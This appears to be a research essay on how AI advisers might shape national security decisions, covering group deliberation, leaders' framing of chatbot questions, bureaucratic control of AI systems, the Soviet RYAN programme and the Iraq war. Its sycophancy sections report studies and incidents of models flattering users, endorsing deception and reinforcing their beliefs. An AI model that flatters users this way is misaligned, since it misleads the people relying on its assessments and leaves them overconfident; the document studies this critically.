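The experiments with AI did not have groups decide on the use of force, and Kertzer and colleagues' groups, which faced foreign policy problems, had no AI adviser. A workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace covered both AI advice and group decisions on force, though only in discussion. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes the workshop, in which experts on technology and on the region worked through an invented crisis where China blockaded Taiwan. At one point, Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences.

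The experts immediately wanted to know how the AI system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its suggestions against those of the people in the room before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh saw ways that AI could reduce groupthink. It could suggest options that nobody had considered, argue against the plan the group preferred, and check that the group had not overlooked a major alternative. It might also stop members from fixing on whichever option they heard first.

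Chivvis and Kavanagh also described how AI could make groupthink worse. If people believed the system was nearly infallible, they might converge on its view, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict it. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, a former national security adviser and secretary of state whose reputation could intimidate even experienced colleagues. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the pressure to agree with the AI would be strongest when time was short, and that keeping a human in the loop might not stop the AI from effectively running the meeting.

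People deferred to Kissinger both because he knew a great deal and because opposing him could be risky. An AI adviser by itself would have influence only for the first reason, but opposing it could also be risky if the leader was known to admire it.

The workshop produced informed opinions rather than measurements. It had no comparison group without AI, and the assistant was hypothetical, so participants could not react to fluent or mistaken answers. The experts' questions are mildly encouraging, but they had come to think about the risks of AI and were encountering the system for the first time. Officials who had used the same tool every day for a year and usually found it right might stop asking how it worked. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected prior experience and training to be decisive, and they wanted officials to learn where a particular system tends to fail before a crisis begins.

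## When the leader asks the model first

Subordinates defer to leaders even when AI is not involved. At a televised meeting on 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin asked his Security Council whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West one last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin quickly said he supported recognition.

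Naryshkin had only Putin's preference to contend with. When a leader has consulted a model beforehand, his advisers must also contend with an analysis that seems to support his preference, and that analysis may depend heavily on how he asked the question.

### From the question to the meeting

The way a leader words a question can narrow the advice he gets, even when the model's answer is honest. Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, a question that took the raid's success for granted and covered only the public mood. An adviser might have asked who would govern Venezuela afterwards, or how many people would die. Grok reportedly predicted celebrations, which turned out to be right, but that prediction didn't answer either of those questions.

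The leader takes the model's answer to his advisers. An adviser who disagrees has to dispute both the leader and the analysis, usually without having seen the conversation. The adviser can't tell whether the leader asked one question or ten, or whether the leader stopped when he liked the answer. If the question was loaded, pointing that out means criticising the leader. The advisers also hear the leader's view early, which narrowed the discussion in Matie Flowers's experiment. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings in 1962 so that his advisers would speak freely, but a leader's absence would achieve less if the advisers all knew what the model had told him.

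No public account shows this whole sequence happening before a decision to use force. Nobody has reported that Trump repeated Grok's answer in a meeting about Venezuela. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) describes close advisers as alarmed by how much weight he gives the chatbot, but the article is a summary of TIME's reporting. South Korea's president did publish a Gemini answer to support his side of an argument, but the argument was about a legal matter.

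The prompts would show how Trump framed his question. In a letter of 28 October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) told him that the law on presidential records covers any prompts he or his staff have used in official work, as well as the chatbots' answers. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) says the signatories, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, also asked for a briefing by 11 November. The letter is partisan and relies on press reports for what happened in the Oval Office. It still raises the practical problem that a president who asks a commercial chatbot about capturing a foreign leader may be revealing a military plan to the company that runs it.

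### Why models flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings of answers. In this training, a separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer by giving each one a score, r. The scores are usually set so that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

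Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Its score will be about 0.2 higher, because the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45 is about 0.2. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Because agreeing earns the higher score every time, the model may learn to agree far more than 55 per cent of the time, turning people's slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

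In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human ratings used in training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Commercial pressure can make this worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

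Estimates of how common the problem is depend on what researchers count. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) disputed the answers that three models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, usually from wrong to right. In about 15 per cent of cases, they changed from right to wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, which has no answer key, by comparing 11 models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

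Magda Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. The effect grew as users sounded more certain. Asking the model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more with users when given their history, especially when that history was a stored profile. A president who states firm convictions to a chatbot that stores information about him would be using it under both of the conditions in which these studies found more sycophancy.

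Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on prompts designed to provoke it, GPT-5 had cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. The systems that leaders can use in late 2026 are newer than those in all of these tests and may flatter less. But a lower average rate helps little if the models still flatter users who are powerful, certain and asking about something with no agreed answer.

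### What flattery does to the user's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, participants talked to a model about a real conflict from their own lives. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again, so users reward companies whose models flatter them.

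Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in experiments with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a subject such as gun control, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect, but participants enjoyed it less and judged it to be highly biased, while they judged the sycophantic one to be unbiased. The increase in certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, rather than from compliments, which users might notice and discount more easily.

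This can happen without false statements, as Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2026 with a version of a classic puzzle. In the original, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried only sets such as 8, 10, 12. Each set fitted, so they grew more confident and never discovered that the rule was "ascending numbers". In Batista and Griffiths's version, 557 people received feedback from an AI system. An ordinary chatbot held back discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People discovered the rule five times as often when the examples were drawn at random from all the sets that fitted it.

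A leader who asks for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack could make the same mistake. Even if every sign the model returns is genuine, he would also need to know what the adversary would be doing if it were not planning an attack.

None of these experiments used a question about foreign policy or the use of force. The benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues used foreign policy questions, but they varied the country receiving the advice rather than the opinion of the person asking. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model becomes more willing to endorse an attack when the user says he favours one, though this would be easy to test. The experiments' participants were also members of the public. Political leaders have more experience of flattery and may be better at discounting it, but that experience comes from people with obvious motives, and a chatbot seems to have none.

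### How leaders choose their evidence

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, a 2026 opinion article for TIME, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by repeating their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". The experiments support this warning, at least for ordinary users. Sycophantic models made people more certain of what they already believed, and people took those models to be neutral.

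Yarhi-Milo's book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) suggests why leaders may be particularly exposed. It examines how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied more on their own impressions, especially from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies mostly inferred an adversary's intentions from its military capabilities. Leaders also gave more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word.

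Two people in the same decision group could also read the same events differently. When the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in the Horn of Africa in the late 1970s, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took it as a sign of Soviet expansionism, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism in a local conflict.

If Brzezinski and Vance had each described the intervention to a chatbot in his own terms, each might have received a well-argued version of his own view. A leader who describes a summit meeting to a model and asks whether his rival can be trusted likewise supplies both the question and most of the evidence. An intelligence agency gives him evidence he did not choose, though its interest in tanks and missiles may strike him as narrow. He loses that evidence when he asks a model privately, unless he thinks to ask what the agency would have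 told him.

### The RYAN programme

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system that expressed its leaders' fear of a surprise nuclear attack as a number. The United States was then expanding its forces and preparing to put new missiles in Europe. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, launched a worldwide effort to detect preparations for an attack. The operation is usually called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. American documents often call it VRYAN, with the V standing for "sudden". The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the computer program at its centre to 1979.

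The leaders' fear determined what the officers looked for. Moscow told KGB stations abroad to watch for signs of mobilisation, such as lights on late in government ministries and blood drives. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and the historian Christopher Andrew, officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

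The program measured what Soviet planners called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of power between the two sides. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review's description of a database with more than 40,000 weighted elements. More than 200 KGB employees did nothing but enter new data.

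The program reduced these data to one number for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. According to Business Insider's account of the board's report, the Soviet Union was strong enough to deter an American first strike at 60 or above, and 70 was a desirable margin. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be "dangerously inferior". According to the board's report, the program was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

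An index of this kind can measure relative strength accurately and still mislead leaders about the risk of war. KGB analysts started from the premise that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, according to a 1988 intelligence estimate quoted by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The index could not test that premise. If American forces grew while Soviet forces stayed the same, the score fell, which looked like growing danger even if nobody in Washington was planning an attack. The estimate also concluded that high-level political concern had led to the intelligence requirements, and that the program's results may then have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The leaders could therefore have taken the results as evidence for what they had already assumed.

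Historians disagree about how dangerous the situation became. In November 1983 the NATO allies held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. A month later, CIA analysts judged that Moscow did not expect a confrontation soon and was "playing up" the danger of war, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 reached the same conclusion. The advisory board later called the analysts' confidence unjustified and wrote that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

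The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that fought for 12 years to have the board's report released, took the report as proof that the scare was real. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study by CIA historians, reached the same conclusion. But some historians have dismissed this research as an "echo chamber" that keeps reusing the same thin evidence, and the Archive itself concluded that Soviet leaders were both genuinely afraid and exaggerating. In 2020 Simon Miles argued from Soviet-bloc records that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for the start of an attack. Even if leaders in Moscow did fear war, that would not by itself prove that anyone was close to ordering a strike, or that a score from the program would have prompted one.

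RYAN added up weighted data, and the people who entered the data had the motive to please, so it was not a sycophantic AI in the modern sense. A language model could combine these roles, because it can find the signs a leader asks about and also write the assessment of what they mean. American analysts made the same kind of error in 1984 without a program like RYAN. They held on to a reassuring conclusion by explaining away the facts that did not fit, as the board complained.

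### The case for a private adviser

Officers in the RYAN operation reported what Moscow wanted partly because their careers depended on it. A chatbot has no career, no rivals and no reason to fear the leader. In March 2022 American officials said that Putin's advisers were too frightened to tell him how badly the war in Ukraine was going. Almost any chatbot with access to foreign news could have given him a franker assessment.

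Rulers who fear a coup may also choose loyal advisers over more competent ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that dictators face this trade-off because a capable adviser is better at judging when to betray them. Software that cannot plot against a ruler could give him competent advice without that risk, though he would still have to trust the company that supplies it.

Privacy might make leaders more candid too. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and less concerned with making a good impression than those who thought a person did. A president who cannot admit to his generals that he doesn't understand a plan could ask a chatbot to explain it, and then question the generals more effectively.

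AI can also change firmly held beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Some systems that flatter users by default can evidently argue against their beliefs when instructed to.

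The most relevant example of frankness is the memo on Iran that de Waal obtained from Claude. In a passage quoted by the World Peace Foundation, Claude warned that the operation carried "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs". It also put the chances of a "Venezuela Model", a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, near zero. That could have been a useful corrective for a president who had just watched the Maduro raid succeed. But de Waal had given no sign of wanting reassurance, and a leader who wants it may word his request differently.

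Warnings from a sycophantic model deserve more weight than its approval. Suppose a leader thinks a strike has a 60 per cent chance of success. An honest adviser predicts success for 80 per cent of strikes that would succeed and 20 per cent of those that would fail, so a prediction of success from this adviser should raise the leader's estimate to 86 per cent. If the leader instead asks a model that agrees with him half the time regardless and otherwise answers as the adviser would, a favourable answer should raise his estimate only to 69 per cent. An unfavourable answer should lower it to 27 per cent, the same as from the adviser, because the model never disagrees just to please him. A leader who treats the model as an honest adviser will therefore be overconfident only when it agrees with him.

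Leaders will probably use such systems whatever the risks. A Lawfare article on a "Presidential Model" argues that a president without one would fall behind company bosses and even his own subordinates. It suggests that AI could have improved American intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Better information might have encouraged caution, because an invasion would have met far more resistance than Kennedy's advisers expected.

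A private AI adviser can restrain a leader or encourage him, depending largely on who configures it and what happens when he dislikes its answer. A president who dislikes a general's advice has to overrule him in front of others, or dismiss him and find a replacement. With a chatbot, he can reword the question or switch to another model without anyone knowing. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot when they had a choice, and a president has more choice of chatbots than most users.

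Showing other people the exchange would remove some of this freedom. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Joanna Bryson (2026), who studies AI and its governance, argues that the more powerful someone is, the more they need to be part of a network that holds that power to account. She also recommends that leaders and experts disclose how they used AI. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she printed the prompt and the name of the system on the slide. If a leader brought his prompt to the meeting along with the answer, an aide could remove his opinion from the prompt and run it again. Advisers could then question the wording of the prompt, which is easier than telling the leader that he is wrong.

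## Bargaining among agencies that own different systems

A leader who consults a chatbot alone can reword the question until he likes the answer. Agencies have far greater resources and can do something similar by building their own systems, choosing the data and adjusting the settings before the leader sees any result. If the defence secretary and the secretary of state bring conflicting AI assessments, the leader has to judge between two systems he doesn't understand, each presented by an official with an agency's interests to defend.

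Allison's account of bureaucratic politics suggests that officials will recommend whatever suits their agencies ("where you stand depends on where you sit"). Records of American crises support a narrower claim, since an adviser's post seems to affect the information he gives the president more than whether he favours force.

### How information becomes influence

Presidents have no time to read every cable and satellite report, so they rely on advisers to collect information and pick out what matters. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) studied 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when a president considered using force abroad. The records contain 5,404 statements that 176 people made in memos to the president or in meetings he attended.

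Schub separated military content, such as the size and location of an adversary's forces, from political content, such as the adversary's unity and resolve and whether winning battles would bring the result Washington wanted. He classified 475 sample texts by hand and used them to train a program, which sorted texts correctly 88 per cent of the time in tests. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

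The State Department's advice was more political than the Pentagon's. On a scale from 0 (military) to 1 (political), it scored 0.16 higher than advice from the Defence Department and the Joint Chiefs in the same crisis. State officials also sounded less certain. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6 per cent of what they said, compared with 5.0 per cent for everyone else. That small gap grew when State discussed politics and the Pentagon discussed military matters.

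Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. A State Department official warned that nobody knew which side the troops outside the capital would take.

Schub found no reliable difference between civilian defence officials and State Department officials in their support for using force. The defence officials took the more aggressive position in 18 of the 61 crises, State Department officials did so in 15, and their positions were similar in the other 28. A president who hears mainly from the Pentagon may therefore get no more encouragement to fight, but he will probably learn more about how to win the battle than about what would follow it. Schub measured what advisers told presidents, but not how presidents used it.

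An adviser's general attitude to force does seem to affect decisions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how readily he favoured force, without using the decisions they wanted to explain. To do this, they trained a model on Cold War surveys of other foreign policy professionals to predict hawkishness from traits such as party, education and military service. The estimates are rough for any one person but more useful for comparing groups.

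The researchers then counted decisions against adversaries, from threats to the use of force, and weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how often he spoke. The predicted number of such decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish mix of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, but eight presidents are too few to be sure.

The study was observational, so the result could arise because presidents who want a confrontation invite hawks to the meeting. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the agenda and comparing meetings within the same administration. They also found that months with more hawkish senior advisers had more military disputes, regardless of who attended the meetings. These checks make that explanation less likely but cannot exclude it.

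Weighting officials' views by how much they speak matters for AI because an official whose system gives him a prompt, detailed answer to every question may take up more of the discussion. If he is a hawk, the discussion becomes more hawkish even though nobody has changed their mind.

Tyler Jost has also compared how 152 countries organised national security advice between 1946 and 2015. In what he calls integrated institutions, agencies can reach the leader and can see and challenge one another's information. In siloed institutions they can reach the leader but can't check one another, and in fragmented ones the leader keeps them at a distance. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their main aims.

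Jost's explanation is that agencies expose one another's mistakes when they compete in front of the leader. But leaders choose these arrangements, and they tend to choose integrated ones when they don't see a well-informed bureaucracy as a political threat. Some of the better record may therefore come from the conditions that made those leaders feel secure. Jost supports the statistics with case studies. For instance, before the United States escalated in Vietnam in 1965, repeated wargames had predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency. In his account, Lyndon Johnson's unusually fragmented arrangements kept such information from shaping the decision.

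### What an agency gains by owning the system

Agencies already influence decisions through what they collect and report. An agency that owns an AI system also controls how information is analyzed. It chooses the model and the documents the model can search, writes the standing instructions, and decides who else may ask questions. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded from their Carnegie workshop that such a system will probably reflect its developers' assumptions, even if unintentionally, and that its owner could gain power over the decision.

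A simple example shows how a setting can contain a policy. Suppose two agencies have the same forecast, a 30 per cent chance that an adversary will attack within a week. Each sets its system to recommend mobilising troops when the expected harm of missing an attack is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm. If p is the chance of attack, M the harm of a missed attack and F the harm of a false alarm, the system recommends mobilising when

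p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

The defence ministry considers a missed attack nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so its threshold is a 10 per cent chance of attack, and its system recommends mobilising. The foreign ministry fears that mobilisation would provoke the adversary and considers the two errors equally harmful, so its threshold is 50 per cent, and its system recommends waiting.

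Two ministries can agree about the danger but have AI systems with different thresholds for issuing a warning, because they disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed threat would be worse. The leader should decide that question himself, but he might not notice it if he assumes that one ministry has better intelligence. Language models usually have no explicit warning threshold, but an instruction to "err on the side of warning" could have a similar effect.

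Owning a system may also help some agencies more than others. Schub argues that military facts are generally easier to observe than political ones. If so, an AI system will have more data for estimating how many aircraft would survive a strike than for predicting whether the strike would bring down a government. The Pentagon could then bring precise numbers to a meeting where the State Department has well-founded doubts but no comparable figures.

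### One shared system

A government could try to avoid a contest between its agencies by giving them all the same system. Small agencies would gain analysis they could not afford alone. Whoever ran the system, perhaps the National Security Council staff or the director of national intelligence, would gain the most, because that office would set the instructions everyone else had to work with.

The agencies would still bargain, but earlier and further from the leader. They would argue over which sources to include and how much harm to assign to a false alarm. In a crisis, the leader would see one assessment and might never learn that his advisers had fought over its settings two years before.

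Groupthink is the more likely failure here because, as the voting example with five advisers showed, sharing a model makes unanimous advice more common and less reliable. A shared system could still improve decisions if it were accurate enough or showed the agencies' disagreements alongside its conclusion.

The United States may not manage to build such a system. Erskine and Miller note that its intelligence community has 18 civilian and military organisations, many of them protective of their roles and reluctant to cooperate. They expect that a consolidated recommendation might just combine several AI outputs or state the little they had in common. A president would then receive the kind of weak compromise that polythink produces, without seeing the disagreement behind it.

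### One dominant agency

Alternatively, one agency's system could become so much better than the others that everyone relied on it. In Washington that agency would probably be the Defence Department, whose budget is more than ten times the State Department's. Chivvis and Kavanagh reasoned that the best-funded agencies would probably develop the most capable systems, and that having a better system could give defence officials more influence in a crisis.

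The leader would see detailed military options with estimated losses and timetables, and much less detail on everything else. Other advisers could dispute the conclusions but could not rerun the analysis with different assumptions unless the Pentagon let them. Many would probably give way, since it is hard to oppose a detailed forecast with a general worry. The resulting agreement would look like groupthink, although some advisers might still have private doubts.

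It isn't obvious that this arrangement would lead to more wars. Schub's comparison gives little reason to think that civilian defence officials are generally more inclined to use force, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned about munitions and the Strait of Hormuz before the attack on Iran.

The figures from Jost and colleagues are less reassuring. Each additional Defence Department participant was associated with about 14 per cent more decisions against adversaries, even after the researchers accounted for the advisers' hawkishness and the agenda. Additional State Department participants made no clear difference. The researchers included participant numbers as controls and did not set out to explain these results, so the results are only a hint that a larger Pentagon presence leads to tougher policy.

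The safer conclusion is that the leader would be less well informed about politics. He might start a war he could win militarily and then fail to get what he wanted from it. He might also reject a limited operation because the system accounted for its military costs but not for an adversary's political weakness.

### Several competing systems

Erskine and Miller think different organisations, and even groups within one organisation, will probably use their own AI systems. They raise this when discussing the promise to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons, and ask whether there will be only one loop. A president considering nuclear use might receive separate analyses from several loops and have no good way to compare them.

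Competition can improve a decision if the leader weighs all the results. Suppose three systems independently judge whether an attack is coming, and each gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of cases where there is no attack. A leader who follows the majority will get a false alarm in about 10 per cent of those cases. But if the leader already wants to strike and needs only one system to support him, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

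A leader determined to avoid war could dismiss a real attack because one system missed it. If three systems each miss 20 per cent of real attacks, and their errors are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will miss a given attack. Having more systems gives an undecided leader more information, but it also makes it easier for a leader who has already decided to find advice that supports him.

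Officials who control access to the leader, such as the national security adviser or the chief of staff, would gain influence because they could decide which assessments he saw. If the leader is undecided, the main danger is polythink, since each agency could defend its position with an expert-looking analysis and none would have to give way. If the leader's preference is known, agencies might compete to produce the assessment that pleases him, and the group could reach a false consensus despite having several systems.

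Jost's distinction between integrated and siloed institutions suggests a remedy in which agencies keep separate systems but let their rivals inspect the sources, change the assumptions and rerun the question. In the mobilisation example, this would quickly reveal that the forecasts were identical. Agencies may resist such access because it would expose their secrets and mistakes, and nobody has tested whether it works with AI.

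### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The American decision to invade Iraq shows that a government can suffer from groupthink on one question and rivalry on another. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, meant to be their most authoritative joint view. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the estimate said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

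The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the main judgements in the prewar intelligence estimate overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed "group think", in which analysts, collectors and managers all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. According to PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, the committee also found that nobody encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* adds that the CIA discarded information that did not fit those assumptions.

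The committee applied Janis's term "groupthink" to thousands of people in several organisations, most of whom had never met. They reached the same view because they shared an assumption and many of the same sources. A common belief can therefore produce something like groupthink without personal loyalty or fear of exclusion.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the estimate itself, arguing that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA considered aluminium tubes bought by Iraq to be parts for enriching uranium, but experts at the Energy Department thought they were probably for rockets. The Energy Department still accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

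The agencies disagreed more sharply about Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. The title of a June 2002 CIA paper called the relationship "murky". Staff in the Pentagon's policy office, run by Douglas Feith, reread existing intelligence reports and told senior officials that the two had a close relationship. Their briefings reached the White House. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found this work legal but inappropriate, because it did not make clear enough that its conclusions differed from those of the intelligence agencies.

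Popular accounts often attribute these briefings to the Office of Special Plans, part of the same policy office. The Senate committee's terms of inquiry list it separately from the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, a small team that studied terrorist networks. Special Plans mainly handled planning for Iraq, and the inspector general found that it had not carried out the disputed intelligence work. In either case, a policy office that favoured confronting Iraq had produced its own assessment and taken it to the people who would decide.

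Whether political pressure shaped the main estimate is still in dispute. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about weapons, a conclusion the Heritage Foundation emphasised. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. Analysts can also adapt to what leaders want without anyone pressing them. The committee could not fully establish what policymakers had received, because the White House refused to give it the president's daily intelligence briefs.

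The administration also went beyond the intelligence it had. When the committee released its last reports on Iraq in 2008, its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said officials had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent" (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*). Better analysis alone would not have prevented that.

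### What rival AI assessments would have added

If each agency had owned an AI system in 2002, the number of assessments would have risen more than the amount of independent evidence. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted inventing it. Any system that drew on his reports could have repeated his story.

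Suppose a leader thinks it 50 per cent likely that the laboratories exist. A system reports them in 80 per cent of cases when they exist and in 20 per cent when they don't. One positive report should raise his estimate to 80 per cent. A second, independent report should raise it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. If both systems rely entirely on Curveball, the second report should leave the estimate at 80 per cent. Two agencies, each with its own system, could honestly present the reports as confirming each other, and the leader would become too confident.

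A system owned by the Energy Department might have produced a stronger case about the aluminium tubes, because that department's experts knew how uranium enrichment worked. But the estimate already included a written dissent from the State Department on the nuclear programme. A senior official told reporters in July 2003 that neither George W. Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate, including that dissent. Another assessment would have helped only if somebody had shown them the disagreement.

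AI might have strengthened the case for a link with al-Qaeda. Feith's staff searched old reports by hand for signs of contact. A language model could have done this far faster and turned scattered meetings and rumours into a persuasive account. The CIA could have used the same technology to show how weak the individual reports were, but a rebuttal is less exciting than an apparent discovery. The president's staff would also still have chosen what he read.

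The largest possible gain was in understanding what would happen after the invasion. When coalition forces reached Basra in 2003, Bush reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" Schub points out that the administration's worst surprises were political, involving Iraqi opinion, sectarian divisions and weak institutions. The State Department knew these subjects better than the Pentagon, but Bush had sidelined it, and in January 2003 he gave the Pentagon responsibility for postwar Iraq.

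Intelligence analysts warned of these dangers in January 2003. They said that Iraq was a deeply divided society and that its groups might fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. The warning had little effect on the decision. An AI system at the State Department could have given the same warning, but rival systems cannot make up for a leader's refusal to hear from the agencies that own them.

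An assessment in October 2002 might also have come too late to change Bush's mind. Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later recalled that when he told Rice his doubts about the war that July, he heard that Bush had more or less decided. The assessment might still have changed votes in Congress, which authorised force in October. The Los Angeles Times reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee in 2004, acknowledged that Congress might not have done so with accurate intelligence.

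### The supplier as another party

Agencies that own a system usually don't own the model inside it. A few companies make the strongest American models and decide how to train them, which requests the models should refuse and when to update them. A supplier has no seat in the decision group, but it can influence the advice of every agency that buys from it.

Erskine and Miller describe how quickly these companies moved into national security. In November 2024 Anthropic made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and Meta opened its Llama models to similar use. In December OpenAI partnered with the weapons company Anduril. Erskine and Miller argue that such deals make the state's military power depend on private systems. They also think the companies have a commercial interest in describing AI as a race against China, because this helps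 them resist regulation. OpenAI, for example, cited that race when it asked for permission to train models on copyrighted material.

A supplier's interests need not favour war. It may want a reputation for safety, or fear the blame if its model contributes to a disaster. The supplier's influence is troubling mainly because the leader can't see it. The leader knows when an adviser comes from the Pentagon, but a model's caution or aggression may come from training choices that no official took part in.

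A legal dispute in 2026 made this influence public. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

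The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood as of mid-November.

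Neither case was about advice on going to war, but the appeals court's reasoning could apply to such advice. A company that can change how a model behaves can also change what the model recommends. Governments have good reason to worry about this, because voters did not choose the company and a president needs to know that a system won't change or become unavailable during a crisis. But every supplier has some of this power, including those that accept the government's terms, so excluding a company that states its limits openly does nothing about the hidden preferences of the others.

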